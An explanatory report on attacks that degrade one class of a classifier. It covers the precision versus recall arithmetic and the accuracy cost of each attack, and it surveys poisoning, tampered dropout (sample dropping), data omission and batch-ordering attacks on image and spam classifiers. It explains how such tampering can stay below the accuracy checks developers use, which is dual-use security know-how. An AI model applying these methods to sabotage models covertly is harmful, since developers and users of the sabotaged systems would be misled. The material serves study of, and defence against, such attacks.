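# Precision attacks and recall attacks on a single class of a classifier

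## Precision, recall and the two ways to make one class fail

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" and "ordinary mail". An attacker can make it fail on one class, called the target class, in two ways. A recall attack makes the classifier miss examples of the target class. If that class is spam, spam reaches the inbox. A precision attack makes the classifier label examples of other classes as the target class, so ordinary mail lands in the spam folder. The attacks are named after recall and precision, two standard measures of how well a classifier handles a class. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) tried to lower one measure or the other while keeping the model's overall accuracy about the same, because a developer who checks only overall accuracy may then notice nothing.

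### From scores to labels

Modern image classifiers are neural networks: layers of simple units, called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result on. The last layer produces one score per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the model picks the class with the highest probability. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding the same amount to all three changes nothing. Adding 2.5 to the last one alone raises its probability to 55%, and the model picks that class instead. An attack on one class therefore has to change the target's logit relative to the other logits, either lowering it on the target's own examples or raising it on examples of other classes.

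The weights come from training. The training program shows the network a batch of labelled examples and computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. For any single example, the step pushes the correct class's logit up and all the other logits down. Only a class's own examples push its logit up, so an attacker who can interfere with those examples has considerable influence over how the network learns that class.

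A large network can overfit, meaning that it fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) lists dropout, data augmentation and weight decay as remedies. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, each neuron drops out with a set probability r, called the dropout rate, and 0.5 is a common default. The program multiplies the surviving values by 1/(1 − r) to keep the expected total the same, so at a rate of 0.5 it doubles them. The weights of dropped neurons do not update on that step. After training, dropout stops and the whole network makes the predictions.

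### Counting the errors

Suppose a mail sorter has three classes, and its owner tests it on 200 messages whose true classes are known. The confusion matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each label the model gave.

| True class | Labelled personal | Labelled newsletter | Labelled spam | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 90 | 7 | 3 | 100 |
| Newsletter | 9 | 45 | 6 | 60 |
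| Spam | 3 | 1 | 36 | 40 |
| Column total | 102 | 53 | 45 | 200 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers. Overall accuracy is their share of all messages: (90 + 45 + 36) / 200, or 85.5%.

If spam is the target class, the 36 spam messages that the sorter labelled spam are true positives (TP). The 4 spam messages it gave other labels (the rest of the spam row) are false negatives (FN), and the 9 non-spam messages it labelled spam (the rest of the spam column) are false positives (FP).

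- Class recall, R = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of the examples truly in a class that the model labels as that class. For spam it is 36/40, or 90%.
- Class precision, P = TP / (TP + FP), is the share of the examples labelled as a class that truly belong to it. For spam it is 36/45, or 80%.

The same calculations give personal mail a recall of 90% and a precision of 88%, and newsletters a recall of 75% and a precision of 85%. This is the "one-vs-rest" method, which treats each class in turn as positive and all the others as negative. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), which sorts attacks on AI services into types, uses this method and then averages the results over the classes in two ways. A macro average counts every class equally, while the largest class dominates a micro average. Both can hide a failure in one class among many. Across a hundred classes, a 30-point fall in one class's precision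 lowers the macro average by only 0.3 points.

The class share, π, is the fraction of all examples that belong to the target class, here 40/200 or 20%. It depends only on the data.

Every error in the table is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, because each cell off the diagonal lies in one class's column and another class's row. For example, the 6 newsletters in the spam column are false positives for spam and false negatives for newsletters. The false positives over the three classes (12 + 8 + 9) and the false negatives (10 + 15 + 4) therefore both total 29, the number of messages off the diagonal. This also means that an attacker cannot damage one class without affecting another. Spam that the sorter misses lowers the precision of the class it is assigned to. Mail that the sorter wrongly calls spam lowers the recall of its true class, unless the sorter was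 already misclassifying that mail.

### The two attacks on the matrix

A recall attack moves correctly labelled examples in the target's row into other columns. Suppose the attacker makes the classifier label 18 of the 36 correctly labelled spam messages as "personal". Spam recall halves, from 90% to 45%. The row total is still 40, because it counts the actual spam messages, and tampering with the model doesn't change how many there are. The attacker can add at most 36 errors this way, which would reduce recall to zero.

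A precision attack acts on the target class's column, which counts the messages the model assigns to that class, so its total can grow. To halve spam precision from 80% to 40% without changing the 36 true positives, the attacker must get the model to label another 45 personal messages and newsletters as spam, raising the column total from 45 to 90. Many such messages are available, since 160 of the 200 messages are not spam.

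The sorter already mislabels 7 personal messages as newsletters and 9 newsletters as personal mail. These 16 are existing errors, meaning examples of other classes that the model got wrong before the attack. Relabelling them as spam also leaves accuracy unchanged, because it replaces one wrong answer with another. The other 29 messages have to come from those the sorter classified correctly.

| | Before | After the recall attack | After the precision attack |
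|---|---|---|---|
| Spam row total | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Spam column total | 45 | 27 | 90 |
| Spam recall | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| Spam precision | 80% | 67% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.5% | 76.5% | 71% |

An attack's accuracy loss is the number of percentage points by which it lowers overall accuracy. In this example, the loss is 9 points for the recall attack and 14.5 for the precision attack, but with different numbers the recall attack could easily have the larger loss.

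The table also shows that precision and recall are not quite independent. The recall attack lowered spam precision because it cut the true positives from 36 to 18 while the false positives stayed at 9. If a recall attack succeeds so completely that the model never predicts the label, precision becomes zero divided by zero and is undefined. A precision attack that makes the model more likely to predict "spam" may raise recall while lowering precision, because the model tends to catch some of the spam it used to miss.

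### Who would want either

Malware writers have an obvious reason to mount a recall attack, since a malicious file is useless wherever the scanner stops it. Attackers have tried this outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes large campaigns around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter so that other malicious mail could get past it. It also describes a case at VirusTotal, a service that pools information about suspicious files, where someone submitted near-copies of one ransomware family so that classifiers would misclassify that family.

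*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) gives two reasons why an attacker might want to make a filter too strict. A business owner might want a competitor's spam filter to block the competitor's incoming orders. And a user whose filter keeps discarding legitimate mail will probably switch it off, which lets the spam through, so a precision attack can end up having the same effect as a recall attack. For antivirus software, *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) adds loss of trust in the product and costly blockages for the makers of legitimate programs.

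Kaspersky Lab (2015), the antivirus firm, stated that in 2012 an unknown source had uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused false alarms at several companies, including Kaspersky. According to Reuters, Kaspersky's scanner had wrongly flagged files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform. Reuters also reported that former employees accused Kaspersky of doing the same to its rivals, which the company denied.

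### The older vocabulary

Security researchers had names for these failures before deep learning became dominant, but the names do not correspond exactly to precision and recall. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) divides attacks by the harm they do. An integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal, producing false negatives. An availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes unusable. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) ties availability attacks more closely to one error, describing them as causing denial of service "usually via false positives". *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) makes the same pairing, with a spam filter as its availability case and a detector of abnormal network traffic as its integrity case.

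If "malicious" is the positive class, an integrity attack is a recall attack on that class, and an availability attack in the 2010 sense is a precision attack on it. But the 2010 sense never became fully standard. A year later, Huang and colleagues went back to counting both kinds of error under availability, so "availability attack" in an older paper may mean either a precision attack or an attack that causes both kinds of error.

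The scheme also assumes two classes. A two-class matrix has only two error cells, so a precision attack on "malicious" is the same as a recall attack on "harmless". Barreno and colleagues limited their 2010 analysis to that case and noted that extending it to more classes was not straightforward. With three classes, a precision attack on one class need not be a recall attack on one particular other class, because the mail wrongly called spam can come partly from personal messages and partly from newsletters. With a hundred classes, the loss of recall can be spread so thinly that no single class's loss stands out.

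Current official definitions no longer refer to the two error types. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as making a model produce the predictions the adversary wants, and an availability breakdown as disrupting other people's timely and reliable access to the service. They describe availability poisoning as typically degrading a model on all inputs alike. By those definitions, an attack that ruins one class and spares the rest looks more like an integrity violation, whether it lowers precision or recall.

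The distinction between error-specific and error-generic attacks is separate from the one between precision and recall attacks. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) introduced the terms because an example in a problem with many classes can be misclassified in more than one way. In an error-specific attack, the attacker wants the example to receive one particular wrong label, while in an error-generic attack any wrong label will do. A recall attack can be either, since a spammer may want spam to arrive as personal mail or may accept any folder other than spam. A precision attack is always error-specific, because every message it moves has to be given the target class's label. Knowing that an attack is error-specific therefore doesn't establish whether the attacker is targeting precision or recall.

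The term "targeted" is even more ambiguous. In the taxonomies of Barreno and of Huang, it means the attacker cares about a particular input or a small set of them. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that others use it for the attacks they themselves call error-specific. Yuan and colleagues apply it to attacks on the precision of a chosen class. The distinction between inputs and classes matters in practice because making a classifier misread one chosen photograph barely changes the recall or precision of its class. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) points out that most work on integrity and backdoor attacks (a backdoor makes the model respond to a hidden trigger) aims at selected instances.

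### Where an attacker can act

There are four places to interfere: the training process, the training data, the stored weights, and the inputs that the finished model receives.

An attacker can plausibly gain access to the training process, because many developers rent machines and send their code and data to a cloud provider. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) treats this outsourced training as a separate setting, in which an untrusted party trains the whole model and the customer can only check the result on held-out data. Yuan and colleagues consider attackers other than the provider itself, including rogue employees and outsiders who slip a tampered component into the software libraries that training programs download.

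Tampering with training data requires less access, because developers who cannot afford to gather and label their own examples collect them from outside sources. The attacker may or may not also control the labels. For example, someone who sends a file to an antivirus company chooses the file, but the company labels it. An attacker who can write to the stored weights, the numbers produced by training, can change the model directly without any training data.

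Inputs are the easiest thing for an attacker to reach, but changing them suits recall attacks better than precision attacks. A malware author can keep altering the malware until the scanner lets it pass, which is a recall attack carried out one file at a time. Someone who wants the scanner to flag a competitor's program can't alter that program. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) use this case in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* to show the limits of attacks that modify inputs. The attacker has to plant examples in the training set instead, to shift the model's decision boundary towards the competitor's app.

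## What each attack must cost in overall accuracy

Developers normally test a finished model on held-out data before they use it, so an attacker who lowers overall accuracy too far risks discovery. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) report in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* that attacks that ruin a whole model are often criticized for this reason. An attack on one class is easier to hide if it lowers overall accuracy only slightly. The arithmetic below assumes that the test data have not been tampered with. Tao and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to the test images could raise the score of a network trained on mostly wrong labels from 9.8% to 100%.

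Powers (2015) points out in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* that accuracy is the average of the classes' recalls, each weighted by its class share. It is also the average of their precisions, each weighted by the share of predictions that go to that class. For the mail sorter, the recalls give 50% × 90% + 30% × 75% + 20% × 90% = 85.5%. The precisions, weighted by 51%, 26.5% and 22.5%, give the same total.

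The first set of weights is the class shares, which an attacker who tampers with the model can't change. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes accuracy as strictly tied to those shares, so a given loss of recall lowers accuracy by a fairly predictable amount. The second set depends on the model's predictions, and a precision attack works by changing them. The same loss of precision can therefore lower accuracy a lot or not at all, depending on which examples the model relabels.

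The formulas below were derived for this report from these definitions and are not a published result. They count correct answers on a test set of N examples, and a prime (′) marks a value after the attack.

### The cost of lowering recall

Before the attack, the target class has

TP = πRN and FP = TP(1 − P)/P.

The second formula rearranges the definition of precision. If the attack lowers recall by ΔR, the model gets πΔR × N fewer of the target class's examples right, so accuracy falls by about πΔR. Recall can't fall by more than its starting value R, so this loss is at most πR.

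Some of the loss may come back. A model that has become reluctant to use the target's label will also stop giving it to some examples of other classes, and it may now label those correctly. If c former false positives become correct answers, then

cost of a recall attack = πΔR − c/N, where c is at most FP.

The formula assumes that the attack doesn't affect the other classes in any other way, though in practice their results shift a little whenever someone retrains a model. It still fits a result from Yuan and colleagues well. They reduced one class's recall from 84.5% to zero on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equal classes, and overall accuracy fell by 8.4 points, compared with a cap of 8.45.

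*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) gives a looser cap on the accuracy loss, the class share. In its example, trucks made up about 3% of a sound classifier's training examples. Changing 48 training labels from "truck" to "car" made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. The paper estimates an accuracy loss of about 2.9 points, but measured accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The tighter cap, πR, may explain part of the difference, since a model that recognised only some of the trucks beforehand had fewer correct classifications to lose. The retrained model may also have improved on other classes. The bound covers only errors on the target class's own examples, so an attack that also damages other classes can reduce accuracy by more, although the paper states that the bound holds for any architecture and any attack method.

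### The cost of lowering precision

To bring precision down to P′, the attacker needs

FP′ = TP′(1 − P′)/P′

false positives. At a precision of 50% that is one for every true positive, and at 25% it is three.

Suppose that the false positives the target already has stay where they are. The attack is most expensive if the model had labelled every one of the new ones correctly before:

highest cost = (FP′ − FP − (TP′ − TP))/N.

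The term TP′ − TP is the gain in true positives, each of which adds a correct answer.

The attack is cheapest if it uses up the existing errors first. Let E be the number of existing errors, including those already labelled as the target class, since they too are examples of other classes that the model gets wrong. If the true positives don't change, then

lowest cost = max(0, FP′ − E)/N.

At overall accuracy A, the model makes (1 − A)N errors. Of these, π(1 − R)N are target examples that it missed, so E = (1 − A)N − π(1 − R)N.

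The mail sorter made 29 errors. Four were missed spam, so E is 25, made up of 16 messages confused between personal mail and newsletters and 9 already mislabelled as spam. Halving spam precision took 54 false positives in total, so the smallest possible drop in accuracy is (54 − 25)/200, or 14.5 points, as in the earlier table. If all 45 new false positives had come from correctly labelled mail, accuracy would have dropped by 22.5 points.

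An attacker can rarely choose individual examples. A general push towards the target class first changes the predictions for examples whose target logit was already close to the highest. Many of these are ambiguous, and a model is more likely to be wrong about ambiguous examples. A real attack will therefore probably include more examples that the model already misclassified than a random selection would, but also some that it classified correctly.

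### An invented example with ten classes

In this example, the test set has 10,000 images in ten classes of 1,000 each, so π is 10%. One model is 98% accurate and another is 80% accurate. Both spread their errors evenly across the classes, so every class has recall and precision equal to the overall accuracy. The attacker either halves the target class's recall or lowers its precision to 50% without changing the true positives.

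| | 98% accurate model | 80% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| True positives before the attack | 980 | 800 |
| False positives before the attack | 20 | 200 |
| Existing errors, including those false positives | 180 | 1,800 |
| Accuracy cost of halving recall | 4.7 to 4.9 points | 2.0 to 4.0 points |
| False positives needed for 50% precision | 980 | 800 |
| New false positives among them | 960 | 600 |
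| Accuracy cost of 50% precision | 8.0 to 9.6 points | 0 to 6.0 points |

The upper figure for recall applies if none of the former false positives becomes correct, and the lower figure applies if all of them do. The difference hardly matters for the accurate model, which has only 20 former false positives.

With the 98% model, the recall attack lowers overall accuracy less than the precision attack, whatever the attacker does. The precision attack needs 960 new false positives, but only 160 existing errors are available outside the target's column, so the attacker must turn at least 800 correct answers into errors. The 80% model has 1,600 such errors available and the attack needs only 600, so in principle precision can fall from 80% to 50% with no change in overall accuracy.

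Halving recall and lowering precision to 50% do not do quite equal damage, particularly for the 80% model. Halving precision instead would mean doubling the number of images labelled as the target, from 1,000 to 2,000. That would lower overall accuracy by 8.4 to 10 points for the 98% model and by 0 to 10 points for the 80% model, so the comparison would be much the same.

### When precision becomes the cheaper target

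Halving a class's recall turns half of its true positives into errors, and total correct answers fall by the same number if no former false positives become correct. Lowering its precision to 50% requires as many false positives as true positives. The precision attack therefore reduces overall accuracy less than the recall attack only if more than half of the final false positives were already errors before the attack.

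For the new false positives alone, the break-even point depends on the model. More than 470 of the 960 (49%) would have to come from existing errors in the 98% model, and more than 200 of the 600 (33%) in the 80% model. These figures rise to 51% and 67% if the recall attack corrects all the former false positives, because it then lowers overall accuracy less. "About half" is a fair rule for both models, though only a rough one for the 80% model.

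The number of classes, as well as the accuracy, determines whether there are enough existing errors. With ten classes of equal size and evenly spread errors, existing errors can make up more than half of the false positives if accuracy is below about 94.7%, and all of them if it is 90% or less. With a hundred classes, those limits rise to about 99.5% and 99%, because each class has few true positives and the attacker therefore needs few false positives, but can still draw on errors from the whole test set.

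The calculation so far leaves out any gain in true positives. Suppose that the attack on the 80% model also raises the target's recall to 90%, adding 100 correct answers. Precision of 50% then requires 900 false positives, all of which can still come from examples the model already misclassified. Overall accuracy rises by one point, to 81%, while the target's precision falls by 30 points. If the new false positives all came from examples the model had classified correctly, the net loss of accuracy would be the same with or without the gain, because at 50% precision each additional true positive requires an additional false positive.

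### How far each attack can go

A recall attack can reduce the target class's recall to zero while the other nine classes still work. Overall accuracy then falls by at most πR, which is 9.8 points for the 98% model and 8 points for the 80% model.

If the model never predicts the target class, its precision for that class is undefined, and the reported value depends on the software. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the function *sklearn.metrics.precision_score* returns 0 with a warning by default, according to its documentation. The user can have it return 1 instead, or leave the class out of the average, in which case the macro average of precision doesn't reflect the model's failure on that class.

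A precision attack reaches a floor above zero if the model still recognises some of the target's examples. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, proved that

P ≥ πR/(1 − π + πR).

Precision has a lower limit at a given recall because the false positives can't outnumber the examples of the other classes. For example, with 100 positive examples and 200 negative ones, a classifier with 50% recall can't have a precision below 20%, because at 20% it has already mislabelled every negative example.

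At full recall, precision can't fall below π, the target class's share of the examples. A model reaches this floor by labelling everything as the target class, and its accuracy is then also π because it gets only the target's examples right. In the ten-class example, precision and accuracy are both 10%, so accuracy falls by 88 points for the 98% model and by 70 for the 80% model. Because the most extreme precision attack makes the model wrong on every example of the other classes, an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to stop far short of it. The floor is lower for a rare class. If the class makes up 1% of the examples, precision can fall to 1% at full recall.

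### Why one threshold moves the two measures in opposite directions

The simplest way to change how often a model predicts a class is to add a constant b to that class's logit. The model then predicts the class whenever the class's original logit minus the highest other logit is greater than −b, so b sets a threshold on this difference, even in a network with many classes.

Raising b lowers the threshold, so examples can move into the target's column but not out of it. As scikit-learn's *Precision-Recall* guide explains, recall can then only rise or stay the same, because its denominator is fixed, while precision's denominator grows. Precision usually falls, because the model was less sure about the added examples. It can rise if the old threshold was so strict that nearly all the added examples belong to the target class. Raising the threshold does the reverse, and Google's machine learning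 course describes the usual result as an inverse relationship between precision and recall.

By this route, a precision attack makes the model use a label too often, which usually improves recall, while a recall attack makes the model use the label too rarely, which usually improves precision.

Small moves of the threshold are also cheap. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, write the accuracy of a two-class classifier as a function of its decision boundary y, where each observation is a single number. The slope of that function is

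p₀f₀(y) − p₁f₁(y),

where p₀ and p₁ are the class shares and f₀ and f₁ describe how the observations in each class are distributed. At the most accurate boundary the slope is zero: an example exactly there is equally likely to belong to either class, so relabelling it costs nothing on average.

Another invented example illustrates roughly how much overall accuracy each attack loses. Two equally common classes have bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the target centred on 2 and the other class on 0. The model labels everything above a boundary as the target.

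| Boundary | Target recall | Target precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 77.3% | 88.0% | 83.4% |
| 1.00 (most accurate) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.75 | 89.4% | 79.8% | 83.4% |
| 0.50 | 93.3% | 75.2% | 81.2% |

Moving the boundary down to 0.75 lowers precision by 4.3 points and accuracy by only 0.7. Moving it twice as far roughly doubles the loss of precision but quadruples the loss of accuracy. Moving the boundary up to 1.25 lowers recall by 6.8 points and accuracy by 0.7. The lost recall alone would lower accuracy by 3.4 points, but the model now correctly labels some former false positives, which adds back 2.7. This gain is the term c/N in the recall formula, and it cancels most of the loss when the boundary is close to the best one.

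Developers sometimes move the threshold for good reasons. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six training losses for models that identify cell types. One of them, logit adjustment, offsets each class's logit according to how common the class is. It raised recall on rare classes but gave them the lowest precision of the six, which the paper attributes mainly to a shifted threshold. A class-balanced loss raised the precision of rare classes by 3.1 points and their recall by 5.4, compared with the standard loss. The trade-off between precision and recall therefore applies to a model whose scores are fixed. Better training can improve both, and an attacker who makes the model worse at telling the classes apart can lower both, as the recall attack on the mail sorter did.

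### Measuring the collateral damage as a ratio

Suciu and colleagues measure the harm to a model's general performance with the performance drop ratio (PDR):

PDR = performance of the poisoned model / performance of the clean model.

A ratio of 1 means no drop, despite the name. Performance means average accuracy on balanced datasets and average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on very unbalanced ones.

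They argue that if a classifier makes few errors, an attacker can cause only a smaller drop in accuracy before someone becomes suspicious. This is plausible, because an owner who is used to 2% errors will notice a few more. But the PDR doesn't capture this well. In the ten-class example, halving the target's recall gives a PDR of 0.95 for both models, if no former false positives become correct. Errors more than triple in the 98% model, from 2% to 6.9%, but rise by only a fifth in the 80% model, from 20% to 24%. A rule allowing any PDR above 0.95 would permit a larger fall in accuracy for the more accurate model, 4.9 points against 4. Comparing error rates before and after the attack would reflect their argument better.

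Suciu and colleagues used the ratio to limit StingRay, their own poisoning attack, which plants training examples to make a classifier mislabel one chosen input. StingRay abandons an attempt if it estimates that the ratio is too low. Across four applications, from image recognition to data breach prediction, the average ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. The lowest value came from an image classifier with about 78% accuracy, so it corresponds to a loss of roughly 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell because the model had begun to mislabel other images similar to the chosen one.

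A ratio that close to 1 is possible even when the classifier misses every example of one class. If performance means overall accuracy and there are a hundred equally sized classes, an attack that lowers one class's recall from average to zero still leaves a PDR of 0.99.

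## Hiding a class from the model during training

A model can't learn to recognise a class without training on examples of it. An attacker could delete the class from the training data, but anyone who counted the examples would notice. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues got the same effect by tampering with dropout, leaving the data intact.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker chooses which neurons dropout switches off at each training step, but can't change anything else, including the training data and the loss. To hide the tampering, the attacker must keep to the developer's dropout rate, r, and ensure that every value leaving the layer is either zero or scaled up as in ordinary dropout. A customer who checks that the layer's outputs are valid for its inputs will therefore find nothing wrong. The attack violates only the assumption that neurons are chosen at random.

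Limiting the attacker to the dropout code is odd, since someone who can replace that code could often sabotage the model more directly. Yuan and colleagues give three reasons for the restriction. Rogue employees and people who tamper with software libraries are more likely to be caught if they change the rest of the training program. A cloud provider can blame an odd pattern of dropped neurons on chance. Some attackers may have access only to the dropout code, for example by breaking into the computer of the employee who maintains a company's machine learning software.

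Sample dropping switches off every neuron in the layer for images of the target class, which an attacker could hardly blame on chance. At a rate of 0.5, ordinary random dropout would switch off all the neurons in a layer of 100 about once in 10³⁰ tries. The attacker could plausibly claim chance only if nobody recorded which neurons were off, and Yuan and colleagues think keeping such records would take too many resources.

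Yuan and colleagues also concede that their implementation takes about as much effort as modifying the deep learning framework. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) class it as an attack on the framework, and rate such attacks as less covert than tampering with random seeds or with the libraries a framework depends on. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a future version might corrupt only the random number generator, but that looks difficult for sample dropping, because the generator receives no information about which image each number will be applied to.

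Making dropout predictable does little harm by itself. In a trial on CIFAR-10, the attacked layer always switched off every neuron for the first half of each batch, and accuracy after 12 epochs (passes through the training data) fell only from 82.8% to 79.4%. Switching off the neurons with the highest values instead left accuracy at 10.5%, about the level of guessing. Both attacks affect all the classes. To target one class, the attacker has to treat its images differently, either by blanking them (sample dropping) or by reserving a few neurons for them (neuron separation).

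### How sample dropping works

The input to the dropout layer is a grid with one row for each of the N images in the batch and one column for each of the layer's M neurons. Honest dropout sets about rNM cells to zero, scattered at random. Sample dropping sets the same number to zero but arranges them differently:

1. It blanks whole rows belonging to the target class, until none are left or it has blanked rN rows.
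2. It subtracts the cells in those rows from the total of rNM.
3. It spreads the remaining zeros at random over the other rows.

If the target class fills a share π of the batch, the other rows get ordinary dropout at a rate of

(r − π)/(1 − π).

With an overall dropout rate of 0.5, the other classes have a dropout rate of 44.4% when the target class makes up 10% of the examples and 49.5% when it makes up 1%, so they train almost normally.

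A blanked row carries no information about its image. The next layer's weights multiply zeros, so their gradients are zero, and no gradient reaches the earlier layers. The row can change only the biases, the constants that later layers add to their sums, and a bias is the same for every image. Training on images of the other classes keeps lowering the target's logit. The network never learns which features should raise it, so it assigns the target's images to other classes.

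The first step requires the true label of every image, which a dropout layer doesn't normally receive. The attacker has to attach a class tag to each example as it passes through the network, or keep a table matching batch positions to labels. An employee with read access to the whole training pipeline could do either, but someone who has only slipped a malicious dropout component into a library might not be able to.

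The target's share of the examples also has to be smaller than the dropout rate. Yuan and colleagues used batches of 128, in which a class with a 10% share has about 13 images. The attacker can blank 64 rows at a rate of 0.5 and 38 at a rate of 0.3, both far more than the number of target images a batch is likely to contain. A spam filter trained on equal amounts of spam and ordinary mail would be much harder to attack, because at a rate of 0.5 nearly half of its batches would contain more spam than the attacker could blank, and the filter could learn from the spam that remained. Trying to hide many classes at once causes the same problem. In such cases the attack slows learning of the target classes but doesn't prevent it.

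### What it did to three image classifiers

The 2023 experiments used CIFAR-10, its hundred-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Yuan and colleagues trained a network of four fully connected layers on MNIST for 5 epochs, a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 12, and a modified version of VGG16, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 for 20. They attacked only the last dropout layer and averaged the results over five runs. They targeted class 0, which is the digit zero in MNIST, planes in CIFAR-10 and apples in CIFAR-100. Attacks on the other classes gave similar results.

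| Dataset | Target recall, clean | Target recall, attacked | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy cost | πR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 0.5% | 97.4% | 88.0% | 9.4 points | 9.7 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 0% | 82.8% | 74.4% | 8.4 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2% | 0% | 60.9% | 59.7% | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |

The last column gives the largest drop in accuracy that the lost recall alone can cause. For MNIST, the fuller formula from the previous section matches the measured drop almost exactly. Zeros make up 9.8% of the test images, so losing 98.4 points of recall lowers accuracy by 9.6 points. The clean model had also wrongly labelled about 20 other digits as zeros. If the attacked model classified all of those correctly, it would regain 0.2 points, which leaves the measured drop of 9.4.

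On CIFAR-10, the clean model had wrongly labelled about 150 images as planes, so the attacked model could have regained up to 1.5 points of accuracy by labelling them correctly. It regained almost nothing overall. Either it labelled few of those images correctly, or it made enough new mistakes on other classes to cancel the gain.

The CIFAR-100 loss is 0.4 points larger than πR, which could easily be due to chance. The best of the five clean runs reached 61.9%, one point above their average.

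Sample dropping does not protect overall accuracy, but with a hundred classes, losing one barely lowers it. A developer who saw 59.7% instead of the usual 60.9% would have little reason to suspect that the model could no longer recognise apples. On MNIST, the loss of more than nine points would be obvious to anyone who knew what a simple network normally achieves.

Precision does not reliably reveal this attack. The attacked CIFAR models never predicted the target class, so their precision for it is undefined. On MNIST, precision was undefined in one of the five runs, 100% in three and 93.3% in one, because nearly all of the few digits that the models still labelled as zeros were zeros. A developer who left out the undefined run would get an average of 98.3%, slightly higher than the clean model's 97.9%, even though the attacked models miss 199 of every 200 zeros.

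### Hiding only part of each image

Yuan and colleagues also tried switching off only 90%, 80% or 70% of the neurons for each target image, with slightly less dropout for the other classes to keep the overall dropout rate at 0.5. On MNIST, recall recovered almost completely even at 90%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, recall improved as more neurons stayed on, but at 70% it was still below the clean model's.

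The neurons that stay on differ from step to step, so over several epochs the network can learn from all of them, but the signal is weak. Ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.9 would multiply the surviving values by ten to make up for the missing ones. The threat model requires the attacker to keep the multiplier of two used for a rate of 0.5. A target image therefore passes on about a fifth of its usual total when 90% of the neurons are off, and three fifths when 70% are off.

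A fifth of the examples was evidently almost enough for handwritten digits. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the datasets, although the networks and the length of training differed too. On MNIST, the attack fails unless the attacker hides nearly all of the class's examples. On the harder datasets, the attacker can drop only some of them, which does less damage but is harder to detect. For example, halving the recall of planes would lower overall accuracy by at most 4.2 points, half as much as reducing it to zero.

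### Leaving examples out

Deleting a few well-chosen training examples is harder to notice than deleting a whole class, and it can make a model misclassify one chosen test image. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) tests this kind of attack. One experiment used a small neural network trained on 400 images of two MNIST digits. Removing 20 of the images worked in every trial when the attacker knew the network's setup. Against unfamiliar networks trained on ten CIFAR-10 classes, the attack succeeded 14% to 25% of the time. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the recall of the target image's class would hardly change either.

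### Changing the order of the examples

An attacker can also leave every example in place and change only the order in which training uses them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, introduced this kind of attack. They explain it by expanding the effect of one epoch on the weights θ:

θ_end = θ_start − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ + smaller terms

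Here η is the learning rate (the size of each step), gⱼ is the gradient of the loss on batch j at the starting weights, and Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. The first sum is the same for any order of the batches. The second depends on which batches came earlier, so an attacker can manipulate it.

In one experiment, Shumailov and colleagues interfered with only the tenth epoch of training. The most damaging arrangement they showed put a single class in each batch, and the model's performance suffered for more than 90 epochs afterwards. Each such batch pushes one logit up and all the others down, so the network shifts from favoring one class to favoring the next. This still attacks the whole model, since every class gets its own batches, and the published measure is overall accuracy.

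Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) came closer to attacking one class in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. Their models mainly predicted from census data whether someone had a high income. They took 50 trained models and trained each for one more epoch, with a chosen ratio of high to low earners among the women in the final batches. They moved the surplus examples to the start of the epoch, so it still used the whole dataset. The most recent batches influence a model most, and this one epoch was enough to shift its accuracy on high-earning and low-earning women. Overall accuracy changed little unless the ratio was extreme.

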